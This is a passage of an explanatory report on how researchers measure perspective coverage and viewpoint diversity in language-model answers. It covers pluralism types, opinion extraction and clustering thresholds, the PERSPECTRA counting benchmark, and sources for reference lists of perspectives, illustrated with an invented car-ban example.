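# Measuring perspective coverage and viewpoint diversity in open-ended answers

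## What does it mean for one answer to cover several perspectives?

An answer's perspective coverage is the share of people's positions on a question that it expresses. The measure applies to questions with no single right answer, such as whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. A good answer to such a question may need to set out several positions and people's reasons for them. Most of the research comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle text, and researchers mostly score answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

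Open questions make up a large part of what people ask chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify 37,426 real chatbot requests, and it labeled 26,070 as open to more than one good answer and 8,817 as closed. Over half of the open requests involved creative writing, while about 23% were analytical or interpretive questions, where differences of opinion are more likely to matter.

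Researchers have no settled vocabulary for perspectives. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers and counts 15 concepts that researchers use to capture a perspective in text, including stance, opinion, claim, argument and value. It uses "perspective" as an umbrella term for all of them. Counting perspectives requires a narrower definition, in which a perspective, or viewpoint, is a position on a question together with the reason or value behind it.

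Suppose that a survey of residents about the car ban turns up five perspectives (the city and the survey are invented):

| Perspective | Stance on the ban | Reason or value behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air | for | Exhaust fumes harm the people who live and work in the centre |
| Street space | for | Streets should be places to walk, play and meet |
| Trade | against | Shops depend on customers who come by car |
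| Access | against | People who cannot walk far would lose the use of the centre |
| Transit first | mixed | A ban is fair only once buses and trains serve the outer districts well |

A stance is only the side someone takes on a claim, whether for, against or mixed. Clean air and street space are reasons for the same stance, but they are two perspectives because a resident could accept either one and reject the other. In *How Different, or Different How?*, Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026) show that two texts objecting to different aspects of animal hunting can get the same score on a five-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. When the researchers recorded a separate stance on each of five concepts, their 364 texts on hunting fell into 35 distinct positions. Even this finer record covers only what a writer is for or against. The reasons are in the writer's arguments, so Daffara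 and colleagues treat argumentation as the core of a perspective.

Chen, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Things from a Different Angle*, built a dataset of 907 debatable claims and over 11,000 short statements of opinion about them. Their definition allows a perspective to be conditional, as "transit first" is. They also group statements that make the same point about a claim into opinion clusters, so a cluster's membership depends on the claim. "The buses are too slow" and "the last train leaves at ten" make the same point about the car ban, that the alternatives are not ready, but they would make two different points about a proposal for night trains.

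### Three kinds of pluralism

Interest in answers that cover several perspectives is part of a wider dispute about whose values a language model should follow. Developers commonly train models on human ratings. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They define three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values and perspectives.

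Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if evidence can settle it or nearly everyone accepts it, and reasonable if inconclusive evidence or substantial public support backs it. Deciding which answers are reasonable is a separate problem. For example, the question of how many cars enter the centre each day has a correct answer, while the question of whether a ban is wise has several reasonable ones. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output for a question *x* equals *W(x)*, the set of all reasonable answers to *x*.

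Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully adopt a perspective, a value or a group's outlook on request. Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each response about as often as the people in a reference population do.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. The possible positions are to expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. A test of Overton pluralism checks whether the output includes the positions that people support. For steerable pluralism, the tester tells the model to prioritize people with limited mobility and checks whether the answer does so coherently. For distributional pluralism, the tester compares the model's response frequencies with the population's, which Wu and Bodhwani set at 50%, 30%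 and 20% for illustration.

A model can pass one test and fail another. A model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half matches an evenly divided city, but each reader sees only one side. A model that perfectly follows the instruction about limited mobility may still produce a text with a single perspective. A reader with one long answer has no frequencies to compare and may not have specified whose view to take, but can still check whether the text includes the reasonable positions. Overton pluralism is therefore the kind that concerns a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues allow one response to qualify as Overton-pluralistic if it synthesises all the reasonable positions, which they note takes a long-form reply.

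Overton pluralism has been studied less than the other two kinds, at least by Wu and Bodhwani's count. They sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism and the human population each one addressed. Some papers were placed in more than one category, and only four of the 38 placements were for Overton pluralism. They included only papers that specified an empirically grounded human population, so the count understates general interest in the idea.

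### Coverage, validity, diversity and depth

In practice nobody has the complete set *W(x)*, so researchers check an answer against a list of perspectives called a reference set. For the car ban, the reference set is the five rows of the table.

Coverage is the share of perspectives in the reference set that an answer expresses, which search engineers would call recall. Validity is the share of the answer's distinct perspectives that appear in the reference set, the equivalent of precision. Wu and Bodhwani argue for reporting both, because a model can look more pluralistic by producing more views, including views without human support. Both scores depend on the quality of the reference set. If the survey missed a perspective that some residents hold, an answer that correctly includes it gets a lower validity score. If the set includes too many perspectives, it risks false balance, in which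 a fringe position is treated as equal to a common one.

Viewpoint diversity can be measured without a reference set. It describes how many different perspectives a set of texts contains, how evenly they are represented and how far apart they are. In *A General Framework for Analyzing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) calls these properties variety, balance and disparity, and finds them in fields from ecology to energy policy. None of them is enough alone. Stirling's example is a community of twenty kinds of beetle, which is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Similarly, an answer that gives four separate reasons why a car ban would hurt shops has a higher count than one that discusses clean air, trade and access, but its perspectives are closer together. An answer full of eccentric, invented views could also score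 well, because diversity doesn't depend on whether anyone holds them.

Depth is how far an answer develops a perspective with reasons, evidence, limits and links to the other perspectives. Researchers have so far measured parts of it. Tarvirdians and colleagues scored what people wrote about a viewpoint from 0, for a bare assertion, to 3, for two or more distinct reasons. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports separately whether a model's explanation of a hard clinical decision mentions a value at all and what proportion of its sentences discuss that value. The models averaged 0.86 out of 1 on the mention measure, balanced across the two possible decisions, but a passing mention is enough to count. The proportion of sentences is more informative, although it measures how much space a value gets, and a writer can fill that space by repeating one point.

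### Three tools for checking an answer

People can read an answer and decide which perspectives it contains, but this is slow and expensive, so most studies use software for at least part of the work.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. For example, it should classify "exhaust fumes make people in the centre ill" as implying "cars in the centre harm health". Sorensen and colleagues suggest using such a model to detect which positions on a list a response entails.

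An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A shared topic also makes vectors more similar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas.

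A judge model is a language model that researchers prompt to score another model's answer, for example by asking it which of the five perspectives on the car ban the answer expresses. It is flexible and needs no special training. Wu and Bodhwani advise comparing its judgments with people's, especially for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

### One answer, many answers, many wordings

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Different perspectives can therefore appear within one answer or across many sampled answers, and diversity within answers can rise while diversity across them falls, or the reverse.

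*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found a case in which answers varied less across samples while individual answers covered more viewpoints. The paper compared a base version of Meta's Llama 2, trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which Meta had trained further to be a helpful assistant. Each version answered 434 contested yes-or-no questions five times, and GPT-4 labelled every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side. The chat model gave many more answers labelled "both", and its five answers to a question agreed with each other more often. Its answers were also far longer, averaging 412 words against the base model's 37, which left more room for a second side. These are small models from 2023, so the result supports the distinction between the two kinds of variety better than it describes current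 systems. The label "both" is also coarse, because it applies to an answer with one reason on each side as well as to an answer with all five perspectives.

Much of the work on sameness in language models measures how much answers vary across samples. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open requests. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8, partly because they shared a prompt. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similarity score of this kind along with a second score, for which a classifier groups functionally equivalent answers and the number of groups is divided by the number of answers. Neither score measures how many perspectives a single answer covers. Fifty identical answers about the car ban, each with all five perspectives, would get the lowest possible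 second score, 1/50, even though every answer had full coverage.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) separates content diversity (what a text says) from form diversity (how it says it). Rewording a text without changing its message is easy, though a new message almost always brings new wording. A measure based on word overlap can therefore give a high diversity score to texts that a reader would see as making the same point. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports low agreement between form-based and content-based measures. The accuracy of the form-based measures dropped steeply on sets of low-quality sentences, in some cases below 40%.

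### Answer A and Answer B

Two invented answers to the question about the car ban bring these terms together.

Answer A develops two perspectives, clean air and access. On clean air, it explains that exhaust collects in narrow streets, that the people living there breathe it every day, and that the gain would shrink if drivers merely moved to the ring road. On access, it explains that some residents cannot walk from the nearest bus stop and many of them cannot afford taxis. It adds that permits for disabled drivers would meet much of this objection and keep most of the improvement in air quality.

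Answer B is a list of six lines:

1. A ban would clean up the air.
2. Shops would lose customers who drive.
3. Disabled residents need their cars.
4. People would breathe more easily without exhaust fumes.
5. Local businesses would suffer if drivers stayed away.
6. Cars should stay because they are part of the centre's heritage.

Each line is an atomic opinion, the smallest piece of text that states one opinion and that a reader can judge on its own. The first three lines match the clean air, trade and access perspectives. Line 4 restates clean air and line 5 restates trade. Line 6 states a perspective that nobody in the survey holds.

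By simple count, B has six viewpoints and A has two. Merging the restatements leaves B with four distinct perspectives, three of which are in the reference set. Coverage is then three out of five for B and two out of five for A, so B's lead shrinks from four to one. Validity is three out of four for B and two out of two for A. B still looks broader, but it gives at most one reason for each perspective and offers no evidence, limits or links between residents' concerns. A reader weighing the ban might want those more than a third perspective. The rest of this report considers whether B is in fact the broader answer.

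## How are distinct perspectives extracted from text and counted?

A reader can see that lines 1 and 4 of Answer B make the same point. To detect this with software, researchers split the text into pieces, use a language model to extract the atomic opinions, rewrite each one to stand alone, decide which are equivalent, group those, and count the groups. Their choices at each step can change the count.

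### Extracting the opinions

Sentences are poor units for counting perspectives, because one sentence can contain two opinions or none. Suppose an answer about the car ban includes the lines "Shops in the centre depend on drivers. They would suffer, and so would disabled residents." The second sentence contains two opinions, and readers need the first sentence to know who "they" are. An extractor should return "Shops in the centre would suffer under a car ban" and "Disabled residents would suffer under a car ban" as separate items.

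Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, compared ways of getting varied opinions out of seven chat models, using 100 open questions that real users had put to a chatbot. Some responses were single answers, while others were turns in a longer conversation or contributions to a group discussion, so Yao first reduced them all to lists of opinions. Yao gave the language model DeepSeek v3.2 each question and response and instructed it to list every statement that someone could agree or disagree with, including judgments, causal claims and recommendations. It was told to leave out plain facts, practical advice, self-descriptions and empty hedges such as "it's complex". It also had to split compound claims and make each statement stand alone, while keeping as much of the original wording as possible.

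Such rules can cause errors. "A ban is fair only once buses and trains serve the outer districts well" is one conditional opinion, and an extractor that splits it into "a ban is fair" and "the outer districts need better buses" wrongly records it as support. Excluding facts is also risky, because a fact is often the reason behind a position. For example, Answer A's case for clean air is much weaker without the fact that residents breathe exhaust every day.

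Yao checked 398 extracted opinions by hand and judged 98.2% correct. This suggests the extractor rarely invented opinions, but the check didn't measure how many it missed. Three runs of the same extractor gave nearly identical lists, with an average overlap of 0.948 out of 1. Replacing it with another model, Kimi K2.5, cut the overlap to 0.57. A third model, GPT-5.4-mini, split compound claims more finely and returned about 16 opinions per response, compared with 12 or 13 for the other two.

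These differences had little effect on Yao's comparison of experimental conditions. Yao ranked 20 conditions by how varied their opinions were, and the rankings from DeepSeek's and Kimi's lists were almost the same (a correlation of 0.986). The differences matter more for counting the perspectives in a single answer.

### Deciding which opinions say the same thing

The quickest way to compare two opinions is to compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings. An entailment model can also compare them, but the test has to run in both directions. "Exhaust fumes make people in the centre ill" implies "cars in the centre harm health", but not the reverse, because cars also injure people in crashes. When only one direction holds, one opinion is more specific than the other. Alternatively, a judge model can compare each pair.

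Any tool has to compare the two opinions in relation to the question. Chen and colleagues used Perspectrum, their dataset of debatable claims, to train and test BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on deciding whether two statements make the same point about a claim. When BERT called two statements equivalent, it was right 85.3% of the time (precision), but it found only 50.8% of the equivalent pairs (recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 63.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for human annotators. A counter that misses this many equivalent pairs counts many restatements as separate perspectives, so its total is too high.

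### Three ways to group opinions

Pairwise decisions don't produce groups by themselves. "People drive to the shops because the buses are too slow" resembles both "shops depend on drivers" and "the buses are too slow", but those two hardly resemble each other. A clustering method has to decide where the middle statement goes. (Some researchers cluster people by their votes on statements instead of clustering the statements.)

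Agglomerative clustering starts with every opinion in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until no pair reaches a similarity threshold. With average linkage, the similarity of two clusters is the mean similarity of all pairs that take one opinion from each. Suppose the middle statement about buses and shops has a similarity of 0.70 to each of its neighbours, which have a similarity of 0.30 to each other. At a threshold of 0.65, the middle statement joins one neighbour, chosen arbitrarily. The other neighbour's average similarity to the new pair is 0.50, which is too low to merge, so two clusters remain.

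Yao clusters with average linkage and a threshold of 0.65. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) applies a threshold without forming clusters. It pools the atomic claims from several answers to a question and calculates the fraction that are distinct, meaning their similarity to one another is below the threshold.

Density clustering finds regions where many opinions lie close together, separated by emptier regions. In HDBSCAN, a widely used version, the researcher sets a minimum cluster size but no single similarity threshold, so the method can find both tight and loose clusters in the same data. It labels isolated points as noise. This is useful for thousands of survey comments, some of them irrelevant, but works poorly on a single answer. With a minimum size of two, HDBSCAN could find the clean air pair and the trade pair in Answer B, but would discard the lines on disabled residents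 and heritage. An answer that stated six unrelated perspectives once each could get a count of zero. In a large pool of comments, the method may also discard a view that only one person expressed, which is a serious loss if the purpose is to represent minorities.

Both methods at least derive the number of clusters from the data. In k-means, another common method, the researcher chooses the number beforehand. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), for example, uses k-means to group book reviews into five clusters.

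Finally, a language model can group a list of opinions directly, using the question as context and following an instruction about how finely to divide the list. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4 three examples and had it group words that named the values behind opinions, such as "joy" and "happiness". Two annotators inspected 1,159 of the groups and accepted about 81% of them as having similar meanings. That figure accounts for words that GPT-4 wrongly grouped together, but not for similar words that it left apart. Direct grouping also has no visible similarity threshold, so the level of detail depends on the prompt and the model, and may shift when a company updates the model.

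### How the threshold sets the count

Suppose an answer contains four opinions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The similarity of *a* and *b* is 0.82, that of *c* and *d* is 0.70, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.40. Average linkage then gives these results:

| Threshold | Clusters | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | {a, b}, {c, d} | 2 |
| 0.75 | {a, b}, {c}, {d} | 3 |
| 0.85 | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 4 |

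At a threshold of 0.65, both pairs merge, and the clustering stops there because the average similarity between the pairs is only 0.40. Raising the threshold to 0.75 separates *c* from *d*. At 0.85 nothing merges, so the count for the same answer is four instead of two.

The effect is as large in real data. Yao collected 20 answers from DeepSeek to each question and counted the clusters in each set. The average was 61.3 clusters at a threshold of 0.55, 114.1 at 0.65 and 182.8 at 0.75. The threshold can also change which condition produces more clusters. When DeepSeek answered as 20 characters with detailed biographies, the averages at the same thresholds were 102.9, 139.2 and 166.3. The characters produced 68% more clusters than the plain model at the lowest threshold but fewer at the highest.

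According to Yao, a high threshold puts almost every opinion in its own cluster, so the count mostly reflects how many opinions the model wrote, and the plain model wrote more. To correct for this, Yao borrows rarefaction from ecology, where researchers use it to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. Yao draws random samples of equal size from each condition, counts the clusters, and averages the counts over 30 draws. At a threshold of 0.65, the corrected counts for DeepSeek were 59.7 without characters and 95.8 with them.

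A threshold that works for one kind of text may fail for another. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers with different ideas, and a threshold of 0.65 would count more than half of those pairs as the same. These were whole answers, which share more material than single opinions do. Yao set 0.65 in a pilot on separate data. Anyone who adopts the method for new texts would need a similar check, ideally against pairs that people have labelled.

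### The problem of grain

Choosing a threshold means deciding how different two statements must be to count as separate perspectives. This level of detail is called the grain of the count. If perspectives are defined by their reasons, two reasons for the same stance count as two perspectives, but the definition doesn't specify how finely to divide reasons. For example, cleaner air and easier breathing could be one reason, or an environmental reason and a medical one.

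The table shows Answers A and B at four grains. At the broad grain, clean air and street space merge into "the centre would be a better place to live", and trade and access merge into "people who depend on cars would lose out", so the survey's five perspectives become three.

| Grain | Distinct items in A | Distinct items in B | A's coverage | B's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance only | 2 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
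| Broad reason | 2 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Specific reason, as in the survey | 2 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Every separate statement | 7 | 6 | no list this fine | no list this fine |

Answer B has better coverage than A only at the survey's level of detail, and the two tie at both coarser levels. At the finest level, A has more items than B because the count includes A's evidence about narrow streets and taxis, its warning about the ring road and its proposal for permits. These develop two perspectives without adding new ones, so counting at this level mistakes depth for breadth.

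One way to decide how finely to divide perspectives is to ask whether a person could accept one and reject the other, the test that separated clean air from street space. Hardly anyone would agree that a ban would clean up the air but deny that people would breathe more easily, so lines 1 and 4 of Answer B belong together. Lines 2 and 5 are less clear, because someone might expect shops to lose customers who drive and still believe that local businesses as a whole would gain from people on foot. People can apply the test more or less strictly.

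The right level of detail also depends on the use. A newspaper that wants to show both sides may need only stances, while a council designing exemptions needs to separate the views of shopkeepers from those of disabled residents. For measurement, the answer and the reference set should have the same level of detail. If an answer says only that people who depend on cars would lose out, a scorer using the survey's list could credit it with the trade perspective, the access perspective, both or neither.

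### Earlier methods and what replaced them

In Perspectrum, people grouped the statements by meaning. Chen and colleagues collected claims and opinions from three debate websites, and crowdworkers checked that each opinion took a clear stance on its claim. Other workers wrote paraphrases, and a web search supplied more sentences. An expert then checked every claim to make sure that equivalent statements were in the same cluster. The clusters contain 2.3 statements on average. This average probably overstates how often people repeat each other's points, because 4,507 of the 11,164 statements are paraphrases that workers wrote for the dataset.

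*PerSphere* (2024) later reused these clusters, taking one statement at random from each to test whether systems can find and summarise evidence for different perspectives. PERSPECTRA, a 2026 benchmark, tries to avoid the work of making such clusters by taking its opinions from an already structured debate site and having a language model write the variants.

Key point analysis starts with a list of perspectives and matches arguments to it. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) gathered 7,000 short crowdsourced arguments on 28 controversial topics. A professional debater wrote the key points, up to seven for each side of each topic, without seeing the arguments. The team had planned to use headlines from a debate website, but these varied too much in specificity and matched too few arguments.

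Eight annotators then matched each argument to the key points. For 72.5% of the arguments, at least 60% of the annotators agreed on a key point, which suggests that a short list by one expert can capture most of what a crowd says. Only 4.7% of the arguments clearly matched no key point, and the annotators could not agree about the other 22.8%. One of these was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push them on their children without exposing them to alternatives. Some annotators matched it to the point that nobody can regulate homeschools, and others to the point that parents are not qualified as teachers. The argument overlaps with both points, so the problem of grain affects people as well as software.

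Bar-Haim and colleagues also tested whether software could do the matching. Comparing BERT embeddings by similarity reached an F1 of only 0.40 out of 1, models trained on entailment data reached up to 0.53, and a larger BERT model trained on the labelled pairs reached 0.68. A better rule for choosing among key points raised this to 0.73. Many errors involved pairs that used mostly the same words but made different main points, such as the statements that women should be able to fight if they are strong enough and that they should be able to fight if they choose to.

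The expert's list was the first part to be automated. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, extracted key points automatically and reported results comparable to a human expert's. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes later systems that cluster the arguments, then write or select a key point for each cluster. Khosravani, Huang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Enhancing Argument Summarization*, select a key point for each cluster. They also propose a coverage measure because ROUGE, a standard score based on word overlap, did not distinguish good key points from poor ones. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a more recent benchmark called PluralEval extracts and clusters atomic opinions from crowd discussions, then uses a judge model to identify which clusters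 an answer expresses.

Hayati and colleagues measured how many perspectives a model can produce before it repeats itself. They asked GPT-4 for an opinion on a statement such as "It's good to be a hard worker", then requested more in steps of three, up to 20. Each opinion came with a stance, a reason and a few words naming the values behind it, which the researchers called criteria. They counted groups of similar criteria. For statements about social norms, the median was eight groups among opinions that agreed and seven among those that disagreed. The medians were four and five for labeling implicit hate speech, and the median was 20 for continuing a story.

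Hayati and colleagues interpret these figures as saturation points that depend on how subjective the task is. The evidence for saturation is weaker than this interpretation implies, because they stopped at 20 opinions and acknowledge that their curves may seem not to have levelled off. The unit they count is also smaller than a perspective. A single opinion about hard work contained three criteria (productivity, success and goals), and at most 20 continuations of one story yielded 47 groups.

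They also asked crowdworkers for opinions and had GPT-4 extract the criteria. The workers' opinions gave slightly more groups per statement than GPT-4's, for example 9.17 versus 8.14 for opinions that agreed with a social norm. A single worker usually produced fewer than GPT-4, but two or more together could match or exceed it.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Yao's study revisits the question with 2026 models and opinions extracted from ordinary answers. Asking "What else do you think about this topic?" over three rounds kept adding opinions, even after the average distance between them had stopped growing. Yao also had copies of a model discuss each question in a group. About half of the clusters from each method were missing from the other, after allowing for sampling noise. The number of perspectives a model can produce therefore depends on how the researcher asks, and there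 may be no single saturation point.

### PERSPECTRA: how well do models count viewpoints?

In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models can count the opinions in a text. They took 100 controversial topics from Kialo, a website where users arrange short arguments for and against a claim, along with 762 opinions on those topics (373 pro and 389 con). For each opinion, they used embeddings to find five related Reddit comments. GPT-4o then expanded the opinion five times, each time borrowing style and detail from a different comment, which produced 3,810 arguments averaging 98 words.

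Annotators checked 100 of these arguments and rated their fidelity to the original opinion at 4.92 out of 5. The Reddit comments scored only 3.31 for relevance to the topic, but GPT-4o seems to have filtered out most of the irrelevant material.

Nie and colleagues built three tasks from this collection, with 500 examples each:

- In opinion counting, the model reads a passage made of several enriched arguments, some of them versions of the same Kialo opinion, and states how many different opinions it contains.
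- In opinion matching, it reads one enriched argument and picks the original opinion from all those on the topic. A second score, stance accuracy, gives credit for any opinion on the correct side.
- In the polarity check, it reads a mixture of arguments and decides whether most of them are pro or con.

The study tested 12 models and measured human performance. The counting error in the table is the average difference between the model's count and the correct count, so lower is better.

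| Model | Counting: exact | Counting: average error | Matching: exact | Matching: stance | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.4% | 3.17 | 6.0% | 10.4% | 29.6% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 15.8% | 2.28 | 66.2% | 77.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.6% | 1.26 | 83.6% | 92.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 1.62 | 71.6% | 86.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.8% | 1.19 | 78.8% | 91.2% | 58.6% |
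| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.2% | 1.25 | 72.2% | 80.4% | 55.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 66.4% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6% | 2.24 | 66.6% | 84.8% | 54.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.6% | 1.21 | 66.0% | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
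| Human | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 85.6% |

Nie and colleagues' claim that people outperform every model by a clear margin holds for exact accuracy in all three tasks, but not for the other scores. GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B had smaller average counting errors than people did, and DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was slightly better at identifying the stance.

Models tend to overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. In one example, a passage of eight arguments expressed four opinions. Four of the arguments were different wordings of the claim that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity, and two made the claim that schools can notice early signs of distress. Models typically found many more than four opinions, possibly because they counted differences in style as differences in opinion. BERT made the same kind of error on Perspectrum, where it missed half of the equivalent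 pairs.

The figures for this tendency come from the 47 passages that all 12 models got wrong. Of the 564 wrong answers, 71.5% were too high, 24.6% were too low and the rest were invalid. These were the hardest passages, so the proportions may differ across all 500.

Some of the high counts may also be defensible. The correct answer is the number of Kialo opinions a passage is based on, so it depends on how Kialo's users divided the opinions. GPT-4o added details to each opinion, and some of those details could be counted as separate opinions. In the matching task, for example, one enriched argument was that trophy hunting pays for conservation and brings money to local communities. Its source was the opinion that hunting helps conservation, but Kialo also lists the benefit to communities as a separate opinion, so a reader could reasonably count two.

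In the polarity check, many errors came from arguments that open with a concession, such as granting that cannabis carries health risks before arguing for legalisation. Of the 34 passages that every model misjudged, 20 had this structure. An opinion extractor could similarly mistake a point the writer concedes for the writer's own view.

Nie and colleagues name three limits: the Reddit comments vary in quality, the three tasks cover only part of pluralism, and people checked only a small sample of the data. The passages are also artificial because they join separately written arguments and may repeat one opinion four times, which a single well-organised answer would rarely do. None of the 12 models is a current leading system, so newer ones may count better. It is harder to dismiss the human result, in which people gave the exact number of viewpoints for only 44% of the passages and were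 off by about one on average. A difference of one viewpoint between two answers is therefore no larger than a human reader's usual error.

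## Where does the list of perspectives to be covered come from?

Answer B's score is three out of five because a survey found five perspectives. If the reference set had contained only "ban cars" and "keep cars", Answers A and B would both have scored two out of two. Reference sets can come from at least five kinds of material, and each kind misses something different.

| Source | What it makes visible | What it tends to miss |
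|---|---|---|
| Debate sites | Arguments for and against, already sorted by stance | Positions between the two sides; how many people hold each view |
| Web documents | Views that someone published, often with evidence | Views of people who don't publish; pages that the search terms don't match |
| Lists that a model writes and people check | Considerations for thousands of questions at low cost | Views that are rare in the model's training text and unfamiliar to the checkers |
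| Public comments and open survey answers | People's own reasons, and how often each one recurs | People who didn't comment |
| Votes on other people's statements | Support from people who would never write a statement | The reason behind a vote; views that nobody put into a statement |

### Debate sites and web documents

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BeRDS, a set of 3,208 contentious questions for testing whether search systems find documents on every side. The questions come in roughly equal numbers from the debate site Kialo, a dataset of arguments paired with counterarguments, and Pew surveys of Americans. GPT-4 wrote most of the perspectives. For a yes-or-no question on Kialo, it took the site's statement of one side and wrote the opposite. Pew's questions offered several degrees of support, which GPT-4 reduced to one supporting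 and one opposing perspective, dropping the positions in between.

BeRDS averages only 2.28 perspectives per question, and most are closer to stances because they lack a reason. Chen and Choi acknowledge this and suggest adding reasons in future work. The number of perspectives depends largely on the form of the question. About 9% of the Kialo questions are not yes-or-no questions, and judging by the averages, these have about a dozen perspectives each. One of them asks for the best alternative to Twitter, and every product that users named became a perspective.

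Chen and Choi searched the web for perspectives they had already listed from other sources, which shows how much a list built from web documents could include. They pooled the top 100 results from several search methods. The pool contained every perspective for 63% of questions when they searched Wikipedia, 89% for a snapshot of 134 million web pages and 81% for pages that Google returned. These percentages may be too high, because a model judged whether each document contained a perspective, and it had many chances to find one by mistake among hundreds of documents.

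Most of the views were therefore on the web, but they were hard to retrieve together. The top five results covered every perspective for at most about 40% of the questions. When a system found only one side, it was usually the side that agreed with the question. Rewording the query to favour the other side shifted the results that way. A researcher who searches for "benefits of car-free centres" would get a list that leans towards the ban. Chen and Choi had some success asking GPT-4 for several perspectives first and then searching for each one, although the list then depends partly on which perspectives GPT-4 generates.

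### Lists that a model writes

ValuePrism goes further and has GPT-4 write the whole list. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang et al., 2023) started with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgments, and filtered them down to 31,000. For each situation, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties, explained each one, and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly either. For lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Each item is close to a perspective because it pairs a value with a side. The dataset contains 218,000 items, about seven per situation.

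Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the dataset, and all three annotators approved 91% of the items, which supports the list's validity. To test its completeness, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues also asked the workers to add anything missing, and the workers did so only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because thinking of a missing item is much harder than judging one that is already there. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that people may recognise a fuller list even if they rarely notice gaps in a shorter one. The researchers trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on ValuePrism and compared its lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. When they set Kaleido to write about 11 items per situation, compared with GPT-4's seven, its lists won 86% of the comparisons for coverage.

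Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have reproduced the values of the majority. They asked 613 people from varied social groups whether they agreed with items from 100 of the situations, and found no statistically significant differences between groups. All 613 lived in the United States, so the result is little evidence about values that matter mainly elsewhere. They also looked for the 41 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found 97.5% of them somewhere in the dataset, but this doesn't show that a right is listed for each situation in which it matters.

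### Comments and votes

Public comments contain reasons that people chose to give. The PluralEval benchmark uses such comments, clustering opinions from crowd discussions. Nie and colleagues took PERSPECTRA's reference set from Kialo instead, and used Reddit comments only for style and detail.

Two careful groups of people can turn the same comments into different lists. In *Interactive Concept Learning for Uncovering Latent Themes in Large Text Collections* (2023), two groups of experts separately identified themes in the same collection of texts about Covid. After two rounds, one group had 16 themes and the other had 14. The first group preferred finer distinctions, but the second group's shorter list covered more of the texts.

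Votes add information about support. On Polis, an online consultation platform, participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. A resident who would never write about disabled access can quickly endorse a statement about it. But the vote doesn't include a reason, and a resident who agrees that shops would lose customers may still want the ban.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest combining the two sources by surveying a population for answers, clustering them, then polling people on which answers are reasonable and dropping those below a minimum level of support. The poll counts how many people find each answer reasonable, which debate sites don't do, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

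### Which views count as reasonable?

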